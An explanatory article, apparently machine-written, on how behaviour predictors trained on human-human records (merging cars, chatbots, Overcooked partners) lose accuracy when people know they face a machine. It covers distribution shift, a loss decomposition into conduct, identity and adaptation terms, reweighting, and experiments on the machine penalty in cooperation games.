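# Why models trained on human-human interaction mispredict people who know they face a machine

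## What the predictor learns from and where it is used

A predictor of human behaviour is a learned model that outputs what a person will do, or what a person means, in a given situation. Engineers build such predictors into chatbots, automated cars, robots and game-playing programs because a machine that works among people has to anticipate them. Many of these models learn from human-human data, which are records of people interacting with other people they believe to be human. Once deployed, the model has to predict people who are interacting with a machine and usually know it. This change in counterpart (whoever or whatever the person is interacting with) can make the predictions worse. Human-machine data, or records of people interacting with a machine, would match the use better, but little or none exists when designers need it.

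### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest case is a car merging onto a motorway from an on-ramp while another driver approaches in the lane it needs. That driver can slow down to let the car in, or hold speed and close the gap. The predictor uses the positions, speeds, accelerations and lengths of the nearby vehicles to estimate the probability that the approaching driver will yield. It is trained on records in which a person drives the merging car, but it is used when a computer is driving, which the approaching driver may or may not have noticed.

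Published models come close to this set-up. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) builds a driver model from highD, a collection of vehicle tracks from German motorways. It deals with cut-ins (lane changes into tight gaps) rather than on-ramps, but the elements are the same. There are four vehicles: the one whose driver wants to change lanes, the one it would cut off, and the leader in each lane. The driver about to be cut off can choose Yield or Maintain. *Generic Probabilistic Interactive Situation Recognition and Prediction* (2018) presents an older ramp model that directly outputs the probability that the main-lane car gives way.

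The inputs help predict which vehicle goes first. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) reports that, in human data from a simplified merge, a vehicle with a larger projected lead at the merge point was more likely to merge first. For a given lead, a vehicle with a greater speed advantage over the other was less likely to merge first.

An automated car needs the prediction to choose its next movement. A human driver on the ramp may inch forward to find out whether the other driver will give way. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) give a simulated car an equivalent method in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*. The software generates many candidate movements, predicts how the surrounding vehicles would react to each, and weights the movements by the results.

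A second example, from language, is a model that predicts what a customer wants from the first message they type in a chat with a company. The predictor takes in the message and a list of possible intents, and picks one. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on about 13,000 opening messages from chats between customers and human agents. They kept only the first message of each chat so that nothing the agent wrote afterwards could reveal the intent.

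In a shared task, the predictor guesses a partner's next move. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup. At every time step, a player can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever is in front. The predictor takes in 64 numbers that describe the kitchen from one player's position (where the partner is, where the nearest onion is, which pots are ready) and outputs a probability for each of the six actions. The *Overcooked* system in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also predicts the partner's behavior before acting, but a language model writes the prediction rules instead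 of fitting them to human play.

### Fitting, and what a low error means

Each record supplies a situation $x$ and what the person then did, $y$. The predictor, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to that action. Carroll and colleagues scored their model with the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over $n$ records of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened:

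$$\hat R(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A confident wrong prediction costs a lot and a confident right one costs almost nothing. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the average is small. Since a flexible model can simply memorise its examples, the developers hold some records back and compute the loss on those as well. Carroll and colleagues fitted on 85% of the data and validated on the other 15%. (Song's method has an extra layer, in that it infers what each driver appears to value and derives the choice probabilities from that, but it too works from recorded choices.)

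A low loss on held-out records is good evidence that the model will do well on more records of the same kind. The argument rests on an assumption that Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, spell out: the average error on a large enough sample approaches the true error when the sample and the cases met in use come from the same distribution. Without that condition the sample error no longer tracks the true one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the difference as a separate term. Let $P$ be the distribution behind the training records, $Q$ the distribution in deployment, and $R$ the expected loss of a predictor $f$. Then

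$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f)$$

The held-out test estimates $R_P$ but gives no information about $\Delta$, the increase in error from changing distributions. In the merging example, a person drives the merging car in every record, training or held-out, so no way of splitting the records can test the predictor on a car driven by a computer. Zhao points out that without some assumption linking $P$ and $Q$, a predictor can be perfect on all the source data and arbitrary on the target.

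The predictor could still work, since drivers might treat an automated car exactly as they treat any other, in which case $\Delta$ is close to zero. But the developer has to learn that from human-machine data or argue for it from what psychologists know about people, because the held-out score cannot show it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) likewise argues that performance claims in general need substantive assumptions that connect the evaluation data to future interactions.

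Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) observe in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* that traffic records are also limited because everyone's movements in a fixed dataset are already settled. A wrong prediction changes nothing in the recording, but on the road it would change how the automated car moves, and so what the other drivers do next.

Overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on the cases that matter. In traffic with only human drivers, Song's best models were right more than 75% of the time overall, but at most 51% of the cut-ins they predicted took place, and they predicted at most 49% of the cut-ins that did.

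### Distribution shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If engineers fit the merging-car predictor to dry-weather traffic and then run it in a snowstorm, that is a distribution shift regardless of who is driving.

Covariate shift changes which situations occur, $P(X)$, but not how people respond to each situation, $P(Y \mid X)$, while concept shift changes how people respond to the same situation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) defines the terms this way and adds that either shift can have an outside cause or result from deploying the model. Tamang and colleagues also call concept shift "semantic shift" and include in it the appearance of categories that were missing from training.

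Suppose that half of the merges in the human-human records happen at short gaps and half at long ones, and that approaching drivers yield 40% of the time at short gaps and 80% at long ones. A well-fitted predictor outputs 0.4 and 0.8. Now suppose an automated car attempts 90% of its merges at short gaps. If drivers respond to each gap as they did before, the overall rate of yielding falls from 60% to 44%, but the predictor is still right for both kinds of gap. This is mild covariate shift. It does more damage when the new situations are very rare in the records. For example, few human drivers would stop dead halfway along the ramp, so if an automated car does, the predictor has to extrapolate from very little data.

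For concept shift, keep the gaps as they were and suppose that drivers who recognise an automated car yield 60% of the time at short gaps, perhaps because they don't trust it to brake. Nothing in the input looks unusual and the predictor goes on outputting 0.4. Its cross-entropy at short gaps rises from about 0.67 to 0.75, where a predictor that output 0.6 would have stayed at 0.67. More human-human records would not help, because 0.4 is the correct answer for human counterparts. (The change could as easily go the other way, with drivers yielding less because they expect the machine to back down.)

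Zhao says the most common mistake in this area is naming a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. Treating the automated car as a case of covariate shift assumes that drivers respond to it as they would to a human driver at the same gap and speed, which is the point in doubt. A real deployment can also involve both shifts at once, so splitting the resulting error into parts takes some care.

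### Why developers use human-human data anyway

Predictors are trained on human-human interaction because large amounts of that data exist before the machine does. A camera above a road can record thousands of drivers merging in front of one another in a day. The exiD dataset, which *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map* (2023) uses, covers 69,172 vehicles at seven German motorway entries and exits from little more than 16 hours of recording. A company with a customer-service department already has years of chat logs, and Zhang and Yu write that firms typically develop and evaluate their chatbots on such transcripts. Records of people responding to a particular automated car or chatbot can't accumulate until some version of it is running, and designers have to choose a predictor before then.

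The alternatives without human data can be worse. A designer could assume that people behave optimally, or that they behave like the machine itself. A program that learns a cooperative game by playing with copies of itself in effect relies on the second assumption. Carroll and colleagues compared the options on records of people playing *Overcooked* with machine partners. The model fitted to human-human play, from only about 16 games per kitchen layout, predicted those people better than the self-trained programs did. Human-human data is therefore a reasonable place to start, though it remains an open question how much accuracy is lost when the partner is a machine.

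### How people know that they face a machine

Concept shift like that in the example requires people to believe something about their counterpart. They form that belief most directly when they are told, by a notice on the screen, an experimenter's instructions or a company's announcement, and in some places the law requires disclosure. Telling people can change their behavior in unexpected ways. Carroll and colleagues told participants that their partner would be an AI, and found that in many games people made no attempt at the task and mostly watched the AI or got in its way. They guessed that these players wanted to "push the boundaries" of the program, and removed 41 such games before the main analysis. That explanation is untested, because the study had no group that believed its partner was human.

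Appearance is another source. The obvious sign of an automated car is an empty driver's seat, but people often miss it. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024) had 37 cyclists ride past a slow car on a closed campus path, with the driver disguised as a car seat on half of the passes (a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine). After four passes without any hint, 30% of the cyclists mentioned in an interview that the driver had been missing. This may be an undercount, since a cyclist can notice something and not mention it. The experimenters then told the cyclists that the car could drive itself and asked them to call out whether anyone was at the wheel, and they were right 93% of the time. In earlier studies with pedestrians, some with conspicuous props on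 the car, people noticed the missing driver in about 80–90% of encounters.

People also sometimes miss a driver who is present. In one of the earlier studies that Berge and colleagues review, only 52% of participants recognised the driver, presumably because of glare on the windscreen. Drivers on a motorway will probably do no better, since they have only a few seconds to look and a worse angle.

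When no visible sign or announcement identifies the counterpart as a machine, people judge by its behaviour. In a driving study, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some participants described the automated vehicles as more aggressive than the human-driven ones, and everyone who noticed a difference also reported changing their own driving. The two types of car differed in colour, which presumably made it easier to associate each with a driving style. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), participants held video calls with an AI without being told it was one, and named the voice, facial movement and lag as giveaways. Some realised within ten seconds, some took more than five minutes, and some never did.

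It is much harder to tell a human from an AI over text. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked in groups of three over text chat, then judged whether each teammate was human or AI. They could also answer "Not sure". Their 1,572 judgments were no more accurate than chance.

People vary in how sure they are that they are dealing with a machine. *RealityTest* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 503 people in the United Kingdom, and 301 of them recalled an occasion when they had been unsure whether they were dealing with an AI or a human. Some eventually found out, and others stayed unsure. Drivers who approach an automated car as it merges will vary in the same way. Some will know it is automated because they have read the company's name on the door, some will suspect it from the way the car moves,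 and others will assume that a hesitant person is driving.

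## Three sources of error, and what the training data cannot reveal

A driver may close the gap on an automated car that is trying to merge because of how the car drove. Perhaps it crept along the ramp, and the driver would have shut out a person who did the same. The driver may instead have seen the empty driver's seat and assumed that a computer will always back down, or may have learned from meeting ten of these cars that they do. In all three cases, the model wrongly predicts that the driver will yield, but the developer would need a different fix for each.

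### Splitting the loss

Write $P(y \mid s, b, t)$ for the probability that a person makes response $y$ in situation $s$. Here $b$ is what the person believes the counterpart to be, human or machine, and $t$ is the person's experience of the machine, with $t = 0$ at a first meeting. The situation covers everything the counterpart has visibly done, such as its speed and whether it hesitated. How often each situation comes up depends on who is driving the merging car, so let $d_{\text{human}}$ be the distribution of situations when a person drives it and $d_{\text{machine}}$ the distribution when a computer does. The average loss of a predictor $f$ is then

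$$R(d, b, t) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid s, b, t)}\big[\ell(f(s), y)\big]$$

A held-out test on human-human data estimates $R(d_{\text{human}}, \text{human}, 0)$, whereas the developer needs to know $R(d_{\text{machine}}, \text{machine}, t)$. The difference between them is the $\Delta$ that Zhao's equation left as a single term. Adding and subtracting two intermediate losses breaks it into three parts:

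$$
\begin{aligned}
R(d_{\text{machine}}, \text{machine}, t) - R(d_{\text{human}}, \text{human}, 0) =\;& \big[R(d_{\text{machine}}, \text{human}, 0) - R(d_{\text{human}}, \text{human}, 0)\big] && \text{conduct} \\
+\;& \big[R(d_{\text{machine}}, \text{machine}, 0) - R(d_{\text{machine}}, \text{human}, 0)\big] && \text{identity} \\
+\;& \big[R(d_{\text{machine}}, \text{machine}, t) - R(d_{\text{machine}}, \text{machine}, 0)\big] && \text{adaptation}
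\end{aligned}
$$

This is a telescoping sum, so the intermediate losses cancel and the equation holds for any values. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the usual two-part version, covariate shift followed by "outcome shift", another name for concept shift. The conduct term is the covariate shift, and the identity and adaptation terms split the outcome shift by why people respond differently. Any of the terms can be negative. For example, an automated car that signals early and always does what it signaled could make other drivers easier to predict.

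The notation treats $d_{\text{machine}}$ as fixed, but the car's own forecasts help determine which situations arise. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys this kind of feedback.

The size of each term can also depend on the order of the changes. Suppose the average loss is 0.16 in human-human traffic, 0.22 when an automated car merges and other drivers take it for a human-driven one, 0.28 when they know what it is, and 0.34 once they have lived with it for some months. Each term is then 0.06. Now suppose the loss would be 0.19 if drivers knew a computer was at the wheel but saw it drive exactly as a person would. Changing belief before conduct would then make the identity term 0.03 and the conduct term 0.09. The terms differ because knowing about the computer matters more to drivers when the car also hesitates, and that interaction is counted in whichever term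 comes second.

One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, where the "players" are the distributions that shifted. Of the rise in loss from 0.16 to 0.28, the rule assigns 0.075 to conduct and 0.045 to identity. This split is fair in a formal sense, but a developer may want a different number. If everyone will know that the car is automated, making it drive like a person would lower the loss from 0.28 to 0.19, and that 0.09 is the figure to use when deciding whether the work is worthwhile.

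It is harder than it looks to show that conduct and identity interact in real people. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Some played with other people and some with language-model agents, and everyone in the main experiment knew which. People cooperated with agents built to be fair about as much as with humans. They cooperated less with agents built to be selfish, and also less with agents that always cooperated. This is what one would expect if the machine label mattered only for some kinds of conduct. But it would also happen if the label always cost the same amount of cooperation and the fair agents' conduct earned it back. To tell these apart, the same agents would have to play under a human label. Wang and colleagues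 did repeat the experiment without telling people what their partners were, and the main results held, which suggests that conduct did most of the work. (People who have been told nothing may still guess, so this is weaker than a human label.)

### An experiment for each term

Ordinary deployment never produces $R(d_{\text{machine}}, \text{human}, 0)$ in pure form, because it requires people who believe the machine they are dealing with is human. An experimenter can create that situation by deceiving participants. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a similar cooperation game, either with another person or with a learning program called S++. They told about half the participants the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

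Comparing the program passed off as human with a human correctly described as human isolates the effect of conduct. Comparing that program with the same program under its true label isolates the effect of identity. The experiment also included humans passed off as machines, so the effect of identity can be measured under human conduct too, which is needed to add the two effects in the other order.

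However, the same program can behave differently in the two conditions, because S++ adjusts to its partner. Its expected payoffs became lower with people who knew it was a program, and it was less likely to attempt mutual cooperation when its expected payoffs were lower. Part of the gap between the two labels over 50 rounds could therefore come from changes in the program's behavior. This is less of a problem in the early rounds, where Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compared people whose partners had made the same moves so far. In the second and third rounds, people were less likely to cooperate with a partner they were told was a program after every possible history. In the first round, before anyone had seen a move, the label made no significant difference.

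A machine that follows a fixed script avoids this problem. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* reports an experiment in which about 2,000 people played alongside the same bots, and the two groups differed only in whether the screen labeled the bots "Bot" or "Player". Because "Player" leaves people free to guess whether a partner is human, the comparison may understate the effect of firmly believing that one is.

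*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) reports an experiment on a simulated road. Thirty people drove behind a slow car and decided whether to overtake it before an oncoming car arrived. In one session they believed the oncoming car was automated. In the other, the experimenter pretended to drive it, using a second steering wheel that was connected to nothing. The oncoming car followed the same script in both sessions. Across 3,438 decisions, how often people overtook did not differ significantly between the two sessions.

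Judging from the reported coefficient and its standard error, that null result does not rule out a difference of up to about nine percentage points where the chance of overtaking is near even. Individual drivers also differed substantially, so some could have become bolder with the automated car and others more cautious. Mohammad and colleagues note that two earlier studies did find drivers accepting smaller gaps in front of automated cars, and that both had told participants beforehand how such cars would behave. So "machine" may be too coarse a value for $b$, since believing that a car is automated is different from believing that it is automated and will always brake.

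An experimenter can test how much conduct matters by holding the label constant and changing the partner's script. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, 2,118 people played a cooperation game with pre-programmed partners, some labelled as bots and some as people. For the same label, participants' odds of cooperating were about four times as high when the partner copied their previous move as when it chose at random. A real conduct term will usually be smaller, because it compares a machine with typical human partners, whose behaviour is less extreme than random choice.

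Measuring adaptation requires repeated exposure. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each meet an automated car 36 times, on motorways, at intersections and at roundabouts. The car was designed to slow them down, treating every meeting as a new game and using a fixed model of how people respond. By the last meeting, the online participants were passing the car more often than at the first, and the simulator participants were getting further along the road. The simulator participants had practised without the automated car until they reached expert scores, which makes it less likely that they improved merely by learning the controls.

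This estimates the adaptation term as the sum defines it, but people may adapt to any driver who is predictably pushy. Without a group that met an equally pushy human driver 36 times, we can't tell how much of the change depended on the other car being a machine.

These experiments all record changes in behaviour, but the terms in the sum are changes in a predictor's loss. To calculate those terms, an experimenter has to run the same frozen predictor on the records from every condition and compare its losses.

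### What reweighting can repair

A developer can do something about the conduct term with the records already in hand. The usual method is importance weighting, which makes each old record count for more or less according to how common its situation will be in deployment. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, define the weight as a ratio of densities. In the present notation,

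$$w(s) = \frac{d_{\text{machine}}(s)}{d_{\text{human}}(s)}, \qquad \hat R_w(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(s_i)\, \ell(f(s_i), y_i)$$

In the earlier example, half of the recorded merges were at short gaps, and the automated car made 90% of its merges there. Each short-gap record gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each long-gap record gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted yielding rate is then 44%, as before. The developer needs to know how often the car will merge at each gap length, but does not need any recorded responses to the car.

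The method works because the human density cancels. Averaging $w(s)\,\ell$ over situations drawn from $d_{\text{human}}$ equals averaging $\ell$ over situations drawn from $d_{\text{machine}}$. But the recorded responses still come from people who believed they were facing a person, so the weighted loss estimates $R(d_{\text{machine}}, \text{human}, 0)$, the loss after the conduct change but before the other two changes.

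The cancellation also requires overlap, meaning that every situation that can occur with the machine must have had some chance of occurring with people. If no human driver in the records ever stopped dead halfway along the ramp, calculating the weight for that situation requires dividing by zero, and there is no record to apply it to. Near-zero overlap is also a problem. Suppose that one merge in 10,000 in the records includes such a stop, and the automated car stops in one merge in 100. A developer with 10,000 records then has about one example, with a weight of 100, and whatever that driver happened to do becomes the forecast. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the general problem as instability in finite samples. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that capping the weights can help if the developer chooses the cap well, though this adds some bias.

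Even where the situations overlap, reweighting may change little if the predictor is flexible enough to represent how people really respond. A predictor that gives separate forecasts for short and long gaps already gives the right answers, 0.4 and 0.8, and weighting the records will not change them. A cruder predictor that gives one number for every merge would learn 0.6 from the raw records and 0.44 from the weighted ones. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove a general version of this for a family of regression methods, showing that without weights, a model that cannot represent the true relationship converges to the best fit for the training situations, which can be a poor fit for the new ones. They also cite experiments on a large neural network in which the effect of the weights appeared early in training and then faded.

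Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compute the weights from the probabilities of a classifier trained to tell training cases from deployment cases. For the merging car, this requires a sample of the situations the car creates. A simulator can supply one before launch, but the simulated drivers need a model of human behaviour, and the obvious candidate is the predictor being tested.

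Cai and colleagues also offer a way to find out which kind of shift reduced a model's accuracy, once a modest amount of deployment data exists. They compare responses only in situations that are reasonably common in both datasets. Their example is a model that predicts whether someone has a job, trained in West Virginia with 70% accuracy and used in Maryland with 61%. If accuracy fell because Maryland has more of the people who were always hard to classify, reweighting the old data may help. If similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, the developer may need new labelled data or new input variables. In traffic, the same comparison would separate the conduct term from the other two combined, but separating identity from adaptation would also require a record of how often each driver had met the car before.

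Some conduct error will look like concept shift. Suppose the automated car brakes in small jerks, drivers react to the jerks, and the predictor's input contains only average speed and position. A jerky merge and a smooth one can then have identical inputs but get different responses, even though drivers would have reacted the same way to a human who braked like that. Cai and colleagues list such unrecorded factors among the causes of a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. Weighting on speed and position can't correct this error, but adding jerkiness to the input could, provided that some of the recorded human drivers also braked in jerks.

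### Why human-human data cannot identify the identity effect

The identity term cannot be repaired in the same way, because that would mean giving more weight to records of people who believed they were facing a machine, and human-human data by definition contain none. If $b$ is treated as part of the situation, the overlap condition fails for every case in deployment, even when the gap, the speeds and the weather exactly match thousands of old records.

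Two populations of drivers might both yield to human-driven cars 80% of the time, while one yields to automated cars 80% of the time and the other 30%. Data on human-driven merges would have the same distribution in both populations, so no method of analysis could tell which population produced a dataset, however large it was.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a related result about a lender whose risk forecasts affect whether people repay. If the forecast is a fixed function of the applicant's details, the records cannot in general separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the details, because the forecast never varies independently of them. The lender can separate the two effects by adding some randomness, so that similar applicants get different forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also find other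 conditions that make this possible, for instance when the forecasts come in a few discrete levels. Human-human data pose a harder problem because $b$ never varies in them.

A developer can still make a prediction by assuming, for example, that people treat an automated car as they treat a learner driver, and then using records of merges by cars with learner plates. The assumption might be a good guess, but those records cannot confirm it. The evidence would have to come from experiments like those above or from the deployed machine.

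Real archives may not fully fit the definition, because some customers in old chat logs probably suspected that the human agent was a bot. Their messages would be useful evidence about $b$, but they are hard to find because the logs seldom record what customers believed. A company could cheaply ask customers at the end of a chat, though those who suspect a bot probably differ from those who are told by a notice.

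### Harder outcomes and worse forecasts

Suppose a developer gets records from the deployed car and finds that the loss has gone up. Some of the increase may come from people's behaviour having become harder for any model to predict, so the increase may overstate how wrong the forecasts have become.

The Brier score makes this easy to see. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome, counted as 1 if the driver yields and 0 if not. If drivers in fact yield at rate $q$, the expected score is

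$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

A forecaster who knew the true rate $q$ would still incur a loss of $q(1-q)$, because individual drivers vary. This term is largest when $q$ is 0.5. The $(p-q)^2$ term is miscalibration, the extra loss from giving the wrong probability.

Take a predictor that learned from human-human merges to forecast yielding at 0.8, and keep the forecast there while the true rate falls:

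| True yielding rate $q$ | Brier score at $p = 0.8$ | Unavoidable, $q(1-q)$ | Miscalibration, $(p-q)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

These are the four losses from the telescoping example, so you can read the rows, in order, as human-human traffic, the change in conduct, recognition of the machine, and experience of it. When the yielding rate has dropped to 0.7, the score has risen by 0.06, and a perfectly calibrated forecast would recover only 0.01 of that. By the last row the total increase is 0.18, and half of it is miscalibration. The terms in the sum are equal, but better forecasts could recover more of each successive term.

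Plain accuracy, the share of cases in which the outcome forecast as more likely occurs, is even less informative. A model that predicts "yield" whenever its forecast is above one half is right 80% of the time in the first row and 60% of the time in the third. A model that forecast the true rate of 0.6 would do no better in the third row, because it would also predict "yield" every time. Retraining would therefore recover none of the lost 20 points, although forecasting 0.8 when the true rate is 0.6 could matter a good deal for whether a car should pull out.

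The score can also improve while the forecast gets worse. If drivers became so wary of the automated car that they yielded 95% of the time, the Brier score would drop from 0.16 to 0.07, even though the forecast, which had been exact, would now be off by 15 points. With the forecast fixed at $p$, a change in $q$ changes the score by $(1-2p)$ times that amount. A ten-point fall in yielding adds 0.06 to the score when the forecast is 0.8, adds nothing when it is 0.5, and lowers the score when it is below 0.5. So a ten-point identity effect on behaviour, found in an experiment, does not by itself determine the size, or even the sign, of the identity term in the loss.

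The fair comparison is therefore with a model trained on human-machine data and tested on the same human-machine cases. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, includes a comparison of this kind using photographs of wheat. Wheat heads are harder to count where the plants grow close together, so a model trained on European fields might do badly on North American ones even if the shift itself had no effect. A model that had seen North American fields reached 63.3% accuracy on the same images, against 49.6% for the model that hadn't, so the shift did reduce accuracy in this case.

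A second, contrasting example in *WILDS* is a model that predicted whether pedestrians stopped by the New York police were carrying weapons. It did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. Training models specifically on those groups and locations did not reduce the gaps, which suggests that the records for them were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

This comparison requires a lot of the data that the developer lacks. To be strictly fair, the human-machine training set should be as large as the human-human one. *WILDS* avoids this requirement for four of its ten datasets, including the wheat photographs, by training on a mixture of old and new data, which may make the new cases look slightly harder than they are. Checking a single forecast takes far less data. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.8 for a common kind of merge, the developer could estimate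 the true rate to within about ten percentage points from 100 such merges by the automated car, which is enough to tell 0.6 from 0.8.

The unavoidable error also depends on what the predictor can observe. Suppose that half of drivers notice that the car is automated and yield 40% of the time, while the other half do not notice and yield 80% of the time. The overall rate is 0.6, and the best single forecast has a Brier score of 0.24. A predictor that could distinguish the two groups would forecast 0.4 for drivers who noticed and 0.8 for those who did not, which would lower the score to 0.20. So even a model trained entirely on human-machine data will still make some errors due to the identity effect if it cannot detect what each driver believes.

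## Cooperation, fairness and trust when the partner is known to be a machine

Experimenters have measured the identity effect most directly in games played for money, where they can control what people believe about a partner and count the resulting choices. People usually cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, a gap researchers call the machine penalty. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) call this a recurrent finding, but they also conclude from earlier reviews that AI has no consistent effect on cooperation. One of those reviews, by Chugunova and Sele, covered 138 papers. As Anwar and Georgalos (2026) summarise it in *Playing Against the Machine*, people facing machines react less emotionally, think less about what is in the other player's mind, and cooperate less.

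To correct a predictor, a developer needs to know how large the gap is and what causes it, because the cause determines whether a gap found in one setting will appear in another.

### How large the penalty is

In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) put 1,988 people into groups of four to play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much of an allowance to put into a common pot that grows and is then split equally. Every partner was a real person, so machine behaviour could not affect the comparison. The experimenters told players in some groups that their partners were people, and told players in others that the other three were machines, described as "computer programs that make decisions".

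Each player received 20 tokens in each of 20 rounds. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6 and was then split equally among the four players, so each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. A player earns most by keeping everything, but if all four contribute everything, each finishes the round with 32 tokens instead of the 20 they would have if nobody contributed.

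The game had five versions. In the baseline, players saw only the total in the pot. In the second, they also saw what each person had given. The other three added rewards, punishments, or both. A player could pay 4 tokens to give someone 12 in the third version, pay 4 to take 12 away in the fourth, and choose between the two in the fifth.

| Version | Gap in contributions, tokens per round (95% interval) |
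|---|---|
| Total only | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| Individual contributions shown | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punishments | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Rewards and punishments | −1.5 to 2.3 |

A positive gap means players gave more when they believed their partners were human. In the first four versions it was roughly three or four tokens out of 20. Rewards alone and punishments alone raised contributions in both kinds of group but left the gap in place. When players had both tools, the estimated gap disappeared, although its interval still includes a gap of about two tokens. Compared with having only one tool, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among people who believed their partners were machines. Contributions were about one token lower among people who believed their partners were human, which could be chance.

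Makovi and colleagues looked for the reason in how players reacted to rewards. After receiving two or three rewards in a round, people who believed their partners were human kept their next contribution about the same. People who believed their partners were machines reduced it, as if to find out whether they could earn the same rewards for less. They stopped doing this when punishment was also possible, even though players used only 2–4% of their chances to punish. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. If it holds, a model trained on human-human games would mispredict people who believe they face machines, even with the full history of the game as input, because they respond differently to the same history.

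In the baseline version, Makovi and colleagues also told some groups that only one or two of the other three players were machines. These groups contributed as much as groups who believed everyone was human. If each machine lowered contributions by a fixed amount, they would have contributed less than that, though more than groups told that all three were machines. People may contribute as they would among humans as long as at least one other person gains from the pot. This comparison was exploratory, and the other four versions did not include it.

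The gap in tokens reflects more than the identity effect defined earlier, because the partners' behavior also differed. In the groups with supposed machines, all four members falsely believed their partners were machines, so each also saw a smaller pot. Someone who tries to match what others give would have contributed less for that reason alone. Players also gave fewer rewards to supposed machines (47% of possible rewards, against 73% for partners believed human, when only rewards were available). A small initial reluctance could therefore have grown over the 20 rounds, as the label's effect seems to have done after the first round in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues.

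Single decisions without feedback avoid this problem. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five two-player games without showing them results between games. (The study's total of 3,552 includes another 647 people who tried to tell the AI's decisions from human ones.) In some games, an early version of ChatGPT decided on behalf of another participant, who received the earnings. In the conditions that disclosed this, each player gave two answers, one in case the other person decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

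| Game | Measure | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: one player can send money, which triples on the way, and the other chooses how much to return | Share who send | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate | Share who cooperate | 56% | 49% |
| Stag Hunt: cooperating pays best if the other player cooperates too, and worst if not | Share who cooperate | 76% | 70% |
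| Coordination: both earn more if they pick the same planet out of five | Share who pick the most popular one | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum: one player offers a split of 10 units, and if the other rejects it neither gets anything | Average offer | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Nearly 2,000 people gave both answers, so even the small differences are statistically clear. Asking each person for both answers makes the comparison precise, but it may also suggest that the answers should differ.

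In another condition, players could not tell whether the other person had handed the decision to ChatGPT. They expected others to delegate often, yet they behaved as they did toward a human. Together with the results from Makovi and colleagues' mixed groups, this suggests that people treat a partner who might be human as if they were human. A predictor fitted to human-human data might therefore stay accurate while people only suspect they face a machine, and lose accuracy once they are notified that they do.

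### Distrust or exploitation

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and take advantage of that. The difference matters for prediction because people who distrust the machine could change their behaviour once they see it cooperate, while people who exploit it have no reason to.

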